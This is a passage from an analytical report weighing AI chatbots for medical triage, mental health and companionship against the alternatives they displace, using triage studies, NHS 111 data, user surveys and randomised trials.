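Bean and colleagues found that information was lost at two stages. First, people often left out symptoms that the model needed. In the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete message, and users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 to 73 percent of conversations, compared with over 90 percent when they had the full scenario. Second, many users did not pick out the relevant condition when a model mentioned it, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions suggested were right. Small differences in wording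 also mattered. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These failures did not appear when AI models played the patients in place of the human participants. The simulated patients chose the right service 57 percent of the time, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. An evaluator who relied on simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how helpful the chatbots were.

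OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT, and Bean and colleagues did collect their data in 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. But when tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right service 64.7 percent of the time, about 20 points more often than the people who used it. A newer model has to improve users' decisions, and a higher score when tested alone does not show that it does.

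A German trial suggests that the gap between a tool's accuracy and its users' accuracy can be much smaller. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people to judge a case, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and asked them again. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada and stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8 percent before and 54.2 percent after). Ada alone had judged 19 of the 27 cases correctly, or 70 percent, so its users' accuracy was within six points of its own.

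The researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so missing information cannot explain why ChatGPT failed to help. Some people interviewed for the same study found the amount of information overwhelming. The trial may make Ada look better than it is, because the researchers chose it for its good results in earlier tests, including one with these cases. Still, the trial shows that a moderately accurate tool can improve people's decisions when its advice is good enough and they can use it.

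### How often do the alternatives get it wrong?

Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, provide the closest to a like-for-like comparison. They wrote 48 vignettes of fewer than 50 words each and gave them to 21 primary care doctors and 5,000 members of the US public. The public answered first unaided and then after searching the web. In the main analysis, the public's answers counted as correct if they correctly distinguished cases needing same-day care from those that could wait. Levine, Mehrotra and others later gave the same task to GPT-3, an early language model, and Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) include its result in their review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*.

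| Who decided | Correct urgency |
|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 91.2% |
| Public, unaided | 74.5% |
| Public, after a web search | 74.1% |
| GPT-3 | 70.0% |

Searching the web made almost no difference to overall accuracy. About 6.6 percent of people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and 6.2 percent from a wrong answer to a right one. A chatbot that replaces a web search is therefore replacing something about as accurate as the user's own judgement, at least for decisions about urgency.

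The public did better on emergencies, getting 87.0 percent correct, but that score counts "see a doctor today" as correct for a heart attack. The figures in the review by Kopka and colleagues imply that people chose the emergency department or an ambulance only 57.5 percent of the time. So the same people missed either 13 or 42.5 percent of emergencies, depending on how strictly researchers scored their answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the stricter scoring for ChatGPT Health.

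Older symptom checkers, which mostly ask fixed questions and follow rules, were about as accurate as the public. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 people triaged an average of 60.9 percent of 45 vignettes correctly, compared with 58 percent for 15 symptom checkers. The symptom checkers recognised 80.6 percent of emergencies, compared with 67.5 percent for people. But according to *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, the apps available in 2020 were less cautious than those of 2015 and missed more than 40 percent of emergencies in the same vignettes.

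The choice of vignettes can change the result as much as the choice of app. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* reports that people recognised 78.6 percent of emergencies when the vignettes came from real patients' descriptions, and 67.5 percent when the vignettes were traditional. But with the patient-based vignettes they recognised fewer of the cases that needed no doctor, 34.6 percent instead of 46.7 percent. Traditional vignettes may therefore make a chatbot's users look less able to recognise emergencies, and less cautious about minor complaints, than they are.

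### Nurses and doctors on the telephone

Most evidence on telephone triage comes from real calls, so researchers need another way to decide which advice was wrong. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked hospital records to 98,946 calls made to England's NHS 111 helpline. A call handler without medical training first assessed each caller with guidance from software, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, called back.

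Of the 3,003 patients whom hospital staff rated as needing immediate or very urgent care on arrival, the clinicians had judged that 493 (16.4 percent) could wait more than six hours. The equivalent figure for the untrained call handlers was 5.3 percent. The handlers missed fewer of these patients because they were much more cautious. They rated about 70,000 of the calls as needing care within two hours, but only about a fifth of those callers went to an emergency department within a day. The comparison is also unfair to the clinicians, because the data include only calls that the handlers had already passed on as urgent, and so omit any emergency that a handler dismissed or sent straight to an ambulance.

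The helpline looks far safer when the same records are used to calculate a rate across all calls. Only 1.7 percent of calls met either of the study's two definitions of possible under-triage, the second being that a patient told to wait was in hospital within a day. That rate gives the risk for a typical caller, while the rate among seriously ill patients shows how well the service protects the people who most need it. A newspaper that compared a chatbot's 52 percent with a nurse line's 2 percent would be mixing these two kinds of rate.

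Other studies rate the calls themselves. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7 percent of calls taken by nurses in Denmark, 7.3 percent of those taken by general practitioners, and 6.1 percent of those taken by other physicians. The nurses were about twice as likely as the general practitioners to over-triage. If safety means missing as few urgent cases as possible, a doctor on the telephone is not always the safest alternative.

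*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* reports a Dutch study in which actors called 17 out-of-hours centres with prepared symptoms, without the staff realising. Staff gave the right advice in 58 percent of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41 percent. On average, they asked only 21 percent of the questions they were supposed to ask. None of the cases was highly urgent, and staff are known to be more accurate with highly urgent ones. Of the telephone studies, this is the most like a chatbot test, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. It also gives by far the worst result for the helpline.

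*Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, a review, cites estimates that telephone triage was safe for 97 percent of all callers, 89 percent of those with urgent problems and 46 percent in studies of high-risk groups. Because the rate varies so much between groups, no single error rate for nurse lines is an adequate comparison for a chatbot.

### One chatbot, several comparators

The next table lists error rates for emergencies and other high-risk cases. Readers can find support in it for almost any view of AI triage.

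| Who decided | Cases | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Health | Four textbook emergencies | 0% |
| 15 chatbots | Psychiatric emergencies | 5.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk respiratory cases | 8% |
| NHS 111 clinicians | Patients rated very urgent at hospital | 16.4% |
| Symptom checkers, 2015 | 45 traditional vignettes | 19.4% |
| Public | Same 45 vignettes | 32.5% |
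| Public | 48 short vignettes, strict scoring | 42.5% |
| Public | 48 short vignettes, same-day care accepted | 13.0% |

If we use the pooled figure of 17 percent, ChatGPT Health looks much safer than the public on strict scoring, slightly less safe than the public when same-day care counts as correct, and about as safe as NHS 111 clinicians. None of these comparisons is sound, because the cases and the definitions of an error differ. An asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences is harder to classify than a man with crushing chest pain, and a hospital's rating on arrival may reflect how much a patient worsened after the call.

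Using one set of cases removes these problems, but the result still depends on whom the chatbot replaces. A chatbot with an error rate of 15 percent on the 48 vignettes that Levine and Mehrotra wrote would make 70 percent more errors than the doctors (8.8 percent) and 41 percent fewer than the unaided public (25.5 percent). If its users followed its advice exactly and would otherwise have either decided alone or asked a doctor, it would reduce errors only when the share who would have decided alone exceeded (15 − 8.8) / (25.5 − 8.8), or about 37 percent. GPT-3, with an error rate of 30 percent, would have increased errors whether it replaced doctors or people deciding alone.

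This calculation treats a missed heart attack and a needless appointment as equally bad, so it is only a first step. An evaluator interested in harm would calculate the two error rates separately and give under-triage much more weight. A very cautious chatbot could then do better than its overall accuracy suggests, as long as the extra appointments did not delay care for sicker people.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that AI advice is much better than nothing and better than what "your second cousin" would offer. These are realistic comparisons for people who cannot easily see a doctor. The Oxford study supports him in one respect, because the models alone scored higher on average than the control group. But people who received the models' advice chose no better than people who did not, so better advice has not yet been shown to produce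 better decisions.

### From wrong answers to harmed patients

A test on written cases counts wrong answers, but whether a wrong answer harms someone depends on several other things, including whether the user follows it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies with real patients, describes one study in which 60 percent of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice, and another in which 53 percent of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Right or wrong, a chatbot's advice changes nothing for a user who ignores it or who would have gone to hospital anyway.

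For a triage error to cause harm, the delay must also affect the outcome. Among NHS 111 callers whom clinicians had judged non-urgent but who were in hospital within a day, 63 percent went home within one day of admission. The delay may have done no harm to many of these callers, but it could have been fatal for a few. A vignette study would score all of them as the same error. It would also miss the benefit when someone whose symptoms get worse returns to the chatbot and receives more urgent advice.

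In the studies with real patients, under-triage rates ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent and over-triage rates from 8 to 29 percent. The lowest under-triage figure may reflect a definition that counted only errors likely to cause harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools, but they were small, so this is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The study with the 17.2 percent rate covered 877 assessments. Even if its researchers had followed every patient and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still have been as high as about 1 in 300, or more than 3,000 per million users.

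## What AI health advice displaces

Wrong advice from a chatbot does the most damage when it keeps a sick person away from a doctor they would otherwise have seen. Pollsters have begun asking users whether a chatbot changed their decision to seek care. Researchers have also studied what happened to other services in England after the health service put its telephone triage online.

### Visits that users say they skipped or made

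In the largest of these polls, West Health, a group of US non-profits, and the polling company Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a quarter of adults had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 84 percent still saw a healthcare provider. Another 14 percent said the AI's advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen.

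Most of these users treated AI as a complement to a doctor. About 59 percent used it for research before a visit and 56 percent after one. But 16 percent used it because they could not get access to a provider, 14 percent because they could not pay for a visit, 27 percent because they did not want to pay, and 21 percent because they had no time to make an appointment.

The 84 percent figure probably overstates how many users saw a doctor about the problem they had raised with the AI. Together, the 84 and 14 percent cover nearly everyone, so the larger group may include people who were never considering a visit. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in early 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found that only 58 percent of people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year followed up with a provider.

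West Health projects that about 14 million adults skipped a visit, which does not fit its other figures. It estimates that 66 million adults have used AI for health, and 14 percent of 66 million is about nine million.

The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 why they used chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent of adults used them for at least one of eight listed reasons, and 15 percent used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A chatbot's answer could therefore have affected whether a little under half of these users went, but Pew did not ask what they decided.

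King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 2,093 adults in Britain. Fifteen percent had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a general practitioner (GP) or another NHS service, and 25 percent had used one in addition to contacting a service. Respondents could choose both answers.

Three of the surveys asked whether AI had led people away from care, and two of them also asked about the opposite effect.

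| Survey | Who answered | Away from care | Towards care |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup, US | Users in the past 30 days | 14% did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen | Not reported |
| King's College London, UK | Anyone who had used AI for health advice | 21% had at some time decided against seeking professional advice | 76% had at some time been encouraged to seek it |
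| eHealth, US | AI health users | 37% were led not to get care | 30% were led to get care |

The last row of the table comes from a May 2026 survey by eHealth, which sells health insurance online. The survey was part of a report on how well people understand insurance. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) gives the figures in the table and adds that 27 percent of users changed nothing. eHealth's press release, *Among insured Americans who use artificial intelligence (AI) for medical advice*, puts the share led away from care at 36 percent.

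The 14 and 37 percent figures disagree less than they seem to, because the surveys asked different questions. West Health asked about a single month and about a visit the person would otherwise have made. Someone who had used chatbots for two years and once decided not to see a doctor could truthfully answer no to West Health and yes to eHealth.

### What "would otherwise have seen" can establish

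West Health's wording is close to the definition of a displaced alternative, so it is more useful here than a question about trust or satisfaction. The answers can show that a substantial number of people believe a chatbot changed what they did. They are weaker evidence of what those people would otherwise have done, because someone who meant to see a doctor might have given up on hearing that the next appointment was three weeks away. The answers also don't distinguish a cancelled visit from one made a month later.

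The 14 percent is a share of people, while a displacement share is a share of uses. If the average user asked five health questions in the month and those who skipped care skipped one visit each, about 3 percent of uses replaced a visit. The survey also misses anyone who died after skipping a visit.

Above all, the answers do not show whether the visit was needed. If a woman has a spreading infection and stays home because a chatbot reassured her, she is worse off. If she only has a cold, staying home saves her an afternoon and frees an appointment for someone else. West Health counts both cases as skipped visits, although the first adds to total harm and the second may reduce it.

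Some users go to a doctor because of the chatbot's advice, which may save someone with early signs of a stroke but wastes an appointment if the problem is trivial. Others could not have seen a doctor. For them, the chatbot replaces their own judgement, a web search or a relative's opinion, and it reduces harm only if they make better decisions with it than without.

EMARKETER notes that eHealth's users were more likely to forgo care than to pursue it, and suggests that chatbots may be giving false reassurance. We can't conclude that without knowing how ill each group was. More serious illnesses would go unseen if both groups were equally likely to be seriously ill, but a chatbot with any skill at triage sends the sicker people to a doctor. For every 37 people who stayed away, 30 went, so doctors would see fewer serious illnesses only if those who stayed away were at least 81 percent (30/37)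 as likely to be seriously ill as those who went.

### "Either bad or nothing"

Robert Wachter, who thinks AI advice is better than none, also thinks "none" is the realistic comparison. Americans may wait months for a specialist and pay hundreds of dollars for a visit. "In many cases, the alternative is either bad or nothing", he said in *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. In Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI*, Laura Adams, an adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, also argues for comparing AI with the care people can actually get, which may be none.

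The surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of users have trouble paying for or getting access to a provider. In West Health's survey, at most 30 percent had either problem, and the share is lower if some people reported both. KFF found that 19 percent of AI health users gave the cost of a provider as a major reason for using AI, and 18 percent said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These problems mostly affect poorer people. Among adults in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32 percent had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

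Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults, so many of the people asking could have afforded a doctor.

Access to care is also a matter of degree. The New York Times interviewed a self-employed woman in Wisconsin who routinely asked ChatGPT whether she could safely skip expensive appointments. She could see a doctor if she was worried enough to pay, so what she would have done without ChatGPT depended on how serious the problem seemed. Even someone with no doctor or insurance can go to a US emergency department, and might if frightened. A chatbot that calms such a person can displace emergency care even though it does not displace a routine appointment.

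Doctors who object to Wachter's argument mostly doubt that chatbots are good at judging how urgently someone needs care. In *AI medical chatbots* (2026), the GP Helen Salisbury argues that a chatbot has to judge risk and urgency as well as name the disease, and that chatbots tend to underestimate how serious symptoms are. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies medical AI, told Riddle that he discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies. He recommends it before or after an appointment, when a doctor can correct its mistakes. Wachter himself says that AI does not replace a doctor.

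Doctors cannot always correct errors in AI health advice. Scientific American describes a 75-year-old man in Seattle who died of a treatable leukaemia. He had reportedly refused treatment because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested he had a rare complication. Doctors had already offered him treatment, so the argument that AI advice helps people who have no other source of care does not apply to his case.

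Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of General Practitioners, raises a different objection in Health Tech World's *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI* (2026). She says long waits should not force patients to rely on AI, and technology must not replace investment in general practice. Her point about what a government should fund is compatible with Wachter's claim about what a patient can do tonight. The two would conflict only if chatbots made governments less willing to shorten the waits. A tool that helped each patient today could then leave later patients with worse alternatives.

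### What happened when England put triage online

England's NHS 111 telephone line answered about 15 million calls in 2017–18. In 2018 the NHS rolled out an online version across the country, hoping to reduce calls. Users answer questions on a website or app, and the service tells them where to seek care and how soon. It follows fixed rules, so it is much simpler than a chatbot, but researchers have studied its effect on other services in more detail than they have studied the effect of chatbots.

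Simpson, Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111*, analysed 18 areas of England. They modelled monthly telephone calls as a function of online contacts, allowing for the existing trend and the season. Each 1,000 online contacts was associated with 1.3 percent more assessed calls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 0.4 percent fall to a 2.9 percent rise. If people were switching from the telephone, calls should have fallen in months with more online use, but they did so in only four areas.

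The two services together advised more people to seek care. For each 1,000 online contacts, recommendations to call an ambulance rose by 6.7 percent, and recommendations to go to an emergency department or to contact primary care, such as a GP, each rose by about 5 percent. We would expect this if the online contacts mostly added to the calls rather than replacing them. But every part of England got the online service at about the same time, so there were no areas without it for comparison, and the rise might have happened anyway. Simpson and colleagues also counted recommendations rather than visits.

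A survey of users helps explain why calls did not fall. In *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, Turner, Knowles and colleagues (2021) asked people what they would have done without the service and which services they had contacted in the following seven days.

| Action | Would have done it without NHS 111 Online | Did it within seven days of using NHS 111 Online |
|---|---|---|
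| Called an ambulance | 1% | 1% |
| Went to an emergency department | 3% | 7% |
| Contacted a GP, walk-in centre or similar | 22% | 43% |
| Telephoned NHS 111 | 21% | 11% |
| Contacted no service | 43% | 31% |

The 43 percent of website users who would have contacted nobody are the closest thing to a measured share of induced use in health triage. Among telephone users, the figure was only 5 percent. Putting a similar set of questions on a website therefore brought in people who would otherwise have done very different things.

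The table also suggests that the online service sent some people to doctors they would not otherwise have seen. The two columns are not strictly comparable, though, because the first covers only people who named a single option, the second allows several, and some people's symptoms will have worsened during the week. Fewer than 1 in 100 users answered the survey. Turner and colleagues also warn that what people say they would have done may differ from what they would have done.

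Taken at face value, the answers imply only a small fall in calls. About 21 in every 100 online users would have telephoned, but 11 telephoned within the week anyway, so the service prevented roughly 10 calls for every 100 users. At that rate, the two million online contacts in 2019 would have prevented about 200,000 calls, a little over 1 percent of the telephone line's yearly total. Simpson and colleagues could easily have missed a change that small. The service may therefore have replaced some calls, but far fewer than one per user.

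Interviews support the same conclusion. In *Will online NHS 111 reduce demand for the telephone NHS 111 service?*, Sampson, Knowles and colleagues found that people used the online service more speculatively than the telephone service and treated its advice as easier to disregard. Some were anxious about telephoning or did not want to bother a health professional. Telephone staff said they had to reassess people who had misunderstood the online questions.

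Whether the extra use reduced harm is unknown. Of the people who contacted a GP because the website told them to, some will have had an infection that needed antibiotics and others a sore throat that would have cleared up by itself. The financial cost is easier to estimate. Turner and colleagues calculated that running both services costs more than running the telephone line alone unless at least 38 percent of telephone contacts move online.

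People may use a chatbot even more speculatively than NHS 111 Online, since they can ask about anything and don't have to answer a long list of questions. If so, the share of uses where the person would otherwise have made no contact could be higher than 43 percent. But a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and discuss treatment, so it may be a closer substitute for a doctor.

### A trial with patients who had already booked

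*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long randomised trial at a large public hospital in China that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers gave half of the patients who had booked with certain doctors free access to a chatbot before the appointment. Seventeen percent of those given access used it.

Access to the chatbot did not materially change how many patients attended, but the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87 percent, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent. These changes matched the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 88 percent of the time, but it recommended tests without reservation 95 percent of the time.

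Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though the result was only marginally significant and might mean they sought less care rather than were healthier. They also said they were less willing to follow their doctor's advice. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, since hospitals in China are known to overprescribe, but others may have been needed.

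The trial shows why an evaluator cannot assume that users who still see a doctor are unaffected. If a chatbot persuades a patient to refuse antibiotics for pneumonia, it has caused harm without displacing a visit. But everyone in the trial had already booked a visit, so it cannot show how many people a chatbot persuades not to book. Researchers could find out by giving a random sample of people access to a chatbot before they fall ill and then following their medical records.

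### Missed emergencies among 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people with new symptoms follow a chatbot's advice on whether to seek urgent care, and 40 of them have an emergency. That proportion is close to the one in the real online questions described in the previous section. Suppose also that people miss 40 percent of emergencies when they decide alone, 25 percent when they rely on the chatbot, and 10 percent when they contact a doctor or nurse. These rates are illustrative, though the rate for people deciding alone is close to the strictest estimate from the vignette studies.

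With the chatbot, 10 of the 40 emergencies go unrecognised. Without it, 4 would go unrecognised if every user had contacted a clinician, and 16 if every user had decided alone. If the emergencies are spread evenly among the users, the break-even share of users who would have decided alone is (10 − 4) / (16 − 4), or 50 percent. Below that share, the chatbot increases the number of missed emergencies.

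| Share who would have decided alone | Emergencies missed without the chatbot | Change with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | +6 |
| 25% | 7 | +3 |
| 43%, as for NHS 111 Online | 9.2 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 13 | −3 |
| 100% | 16 | −6 |

The table leaves out people who would see a doctor whatever the chatbot said, because the number of emergencies missed among them stays the same. If they make up 800 of every 1,000 users, the changes in missed emergencies are a fifth as large, but the break-even share is still 50 percent.

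The break-even share depends on how well people decide with the chatbot. The share falls to 33 percent if they miss 20 percent of emergencies and rises to 83 percent if they miss 35 percent. Whatever source of advice it replaces, a chatbot reduces missed emergencies if its users miss fewer than 10 percent and increases them if its users miss more than 40 percent. In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots chose no better than people using their normal sources. If that is still true, chatbot users miss close to 40 percent, and very few of them could be diverted from a clinician before missed emergencies rose. If newer models have brought that figure near 10 percent, chatbots would reduce missed emergencies for almost any mix of alternatives.

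Between those limits, whether the chatbot raises or lowers the number of missed emergencies depends only on what the 40 seriously ill people would have done without it. In the NHS 111 Online mix, 430 of the 1,000 users would have decided alone. If only 10 of the 40 emergencies are among those 430 people, clinicians would have missed 3 emergencies and people deciding alone would have missed 4, so the chatbot raises the total from 7 to 10. If 30 of the 40 are among them, the chatbot lowers the total from 13 to 10. In both cases, a survey of the users would show the same number of people who would have decided alone.

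None of the surveys reports these alternatives separately for people who turned out to be seriously ill. Most of these people might have contacted a clinician without AI advice, since people in severe pain are more likely to call somebody. But some strokes and heart attacks begin with mild or vague symptoms that people ignore, and people who cannot afford a doctor are often in worse health. A researcher could ask emergency patients who had consulted a chatbot what they would have done without it, although this would miss anyone who never reached hospital.

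The chatbot can also cause unneeded visits. If it prompts 5 percent of the 960 people without an emergency to see a doctor, that adds 48 visits. In the case where 75 percent would have decided alone, it also prevents three missed emergencies, which works out to 16 extra visits for each one prevented. Most people would accept 16 extra visits to catch a stroke, unless those visits delayed care for patients who were just as ill.

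### Checking an AI against a physician

Regulators can supervise a medical AI closely without learning what it displaces. For example, a regulator might let an AI issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, provided that a doctor approves every prescription at first and later regularly checks a sample.

Such checks compare the AI's decisions with a physician's judgement, so they can catch a wrong prescription. They do not show whether the patient would otherwise have seen a dermatologist, bought a cream at a pharmacy or left the acne untreated. What the AI replaces makes little difference for acne, but it could matter much more if the AI renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient who would otherwise have seen a doctor loses a chance to have a new problem noticed, while one who would have run out of blood pressure tablets is better protected from a stroke.

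## Advice on mental health, law and money, where the alternative may be nothing

Someone who is depressed, has received an eviction notice or has savings to invest may not have access to a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get inadequate or no legal help with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. For many users, automated advice on these subjects replaces a web search, a friend's opinion or doing nothing.

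Doing nothing has its own risks. Depression may lift or deepen while a person waits. A tenant who ignores an eviction lawsuit usually loses by default, and inflation erodes savings left in cash. Mental health researchers often estimate what happens to untreated people by using a waiting-list control, a group that gets the treatment only after the trial ends.

### Therabot and its waiting list

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). They gave 106 people the chatbot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it in the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more with Therabot for all three conditions.

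Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent for depression and 31 percent for anxiety. These figures measure how much Therabot's users changed from the start of the trial, but people on the waiting list improved too. Over eight weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points on the waiting list. The chatbot's estimated effect is the difference of 3.7 points, a little under half of the users' improvement.

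A waiting list is a reasonable comparison for people who would otherwise have gone untreated, and almost 75 percent of the Therabot group were in no other treatment. But people who expect treatment in two months may put off looking for help they would otherwise have sought, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. The participants also knew whether they had the chatbot, so part of the effect may have come from their expectations or from the daily attention.

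The trial cannot show how Therabot compares with a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, said the results were comparable to the best outpatient cognitive therapy, but that comparison relies on other studies with other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial against in-person therapy of similar length. Their staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, while most people who confide in a chatbot at home have no staff watching.

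People on a waiting list can improve so much that a treatment shows no clear benefit over waiting. *Anna vs. Judith* tested two AI therapies for social anxiety in a trial of 102 adults. Both treated groups improved substantially in four weeks, but the waiting group also improved, and neither therapy was clearly better than waiting. A month later, one therapy was clearly better than waiting.

### A chatbot compared with group therapy

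*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, compared a chatbot called Kai with face-to-face group therapy as well as a waiting list. The study assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to one of the three for 12 weeks. A second paper by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), describes the same design with 977 students and gives the average scores below, where lower is better.

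| | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

The chatbot group ended about two points better on anxiety than the waiting group, and more than half of that gap arose because the waiting students got worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, and Israel's war with Iran that June may explain their decline. In Therabot's trial, the waiting group improved. The effect of inaction can differ between populations, even in direction, so an evaluator cannot assume that an estimate from another study applies.

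Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety. But group therapy did no better than waiting, so this result is weak evidence of how Kai would compare with a therapy that works for anxiety. The depression scores are more informative because group therapy did reduce depression, by 1.25 points relative to waiting. Kai reduced it by 1.91 points, but the difference between the two treatments was not significant under the study's stricter threshold.

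The students had fairly mild symptoms on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who had a severe psychiatric disorder or was already in psychotherapy, so the results do not show what happens when a patient leaves a therapist for a chatbot. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that the software flagged as risky. According to HCPLive, Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

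*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa, another chatbot, among patients in London waiting for NHS talking therapy. Depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. It did test the chatbot as a health service might use it, as a complement to therapy for patients still waiting for a therapist.

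Most people who discuss their feelings with an AI use a general-purpose chatbot rather than Therabot or Kai. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* is somewhat reassuring about general-purpose chatbots, because it found that both ChatGPT and a therapy chatbot reduced depressive symptoms over three weeks compared with no intervention.

### Who would have seen a therapist?

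None of these trials measured how many of a chatbot's ordinary users would otherwise have seen a therapist, called a crisis line or talked to someone they know. The closest evidence is that 75 percent of the Therabot participants were not in treatment at the time, but some of them might have found a therapist the following month. The other 25 percent may have used Therabot alongside their existing treatment.

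The unknown share of users who would otherwise have done nothing matters most when therapy works much better than the chatbot. Suppose therapy lowers depression scores by 4 points relative to doing nothing, and a chatbot lowers them by 2. If every user would otherwise have had therapy or done nothing, the chatbot improves the average outcome only if more than half would have done nothing. If the chatbot lowers scores by only 1 point, that share must exceed 75 percent. A chatbot that worked as well as therapy would improve the average if any of its users would have done nothing.

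An average score is also a poor guide to suicide risk. A person in crisis who turns to a chatbot instead of a crisis line may lose the help most likely to keep them alive. But for someone who would otherwise have told nobody, a chatbot that displays a crisis number may be the only route to help. Therabot has a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. The trials of a few hundred closely watched participants cannot show which case is more common, and neither can a general survey of users.

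### Companions and lonely people

People also use chatbots for company, and the chatbot may then be replacing a friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a survey by Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

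Companion users may be lonelier than other young people because chatbots displace friends, or because lonely people are more likely to look for company from a chatbot. Suppose 40 percent of companion users are lonely, compared with 25 percent of other young people. If 25 percent of the users were lonely before they started, the companion has made 15 in every 100 lonely. If 55 percent were lonely before, it has relieved the loneliness of 15 in every 100. A survey taken afterwards would find the same 40 and 25 percent in both cases. A third cause, such as moving to a new town, could also produce both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether companions supplement human relationships or replace them.

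Other answers in the survey narrow the possibilities a little. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used an AI companion, nearly four-fifths of companion users would still have such a friend. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scrolled through online content when lonely. For many of them, an evening with a chatbot may replace an evening on TikTok and displace very little human contact.

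Shoshani and colleagues provide evidence that loneliness can precede heavier chatbot use. They measured students' loneliness before anyone had the chatbot, Kai, and the loneliest students went on to use it for about two hours a week, compared with one hour for the least lonely. The lonelier students also had larger reductions in anxiety.

There is also experimental evidence for displacement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked access to the main services. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Their working hours did not change measurably.

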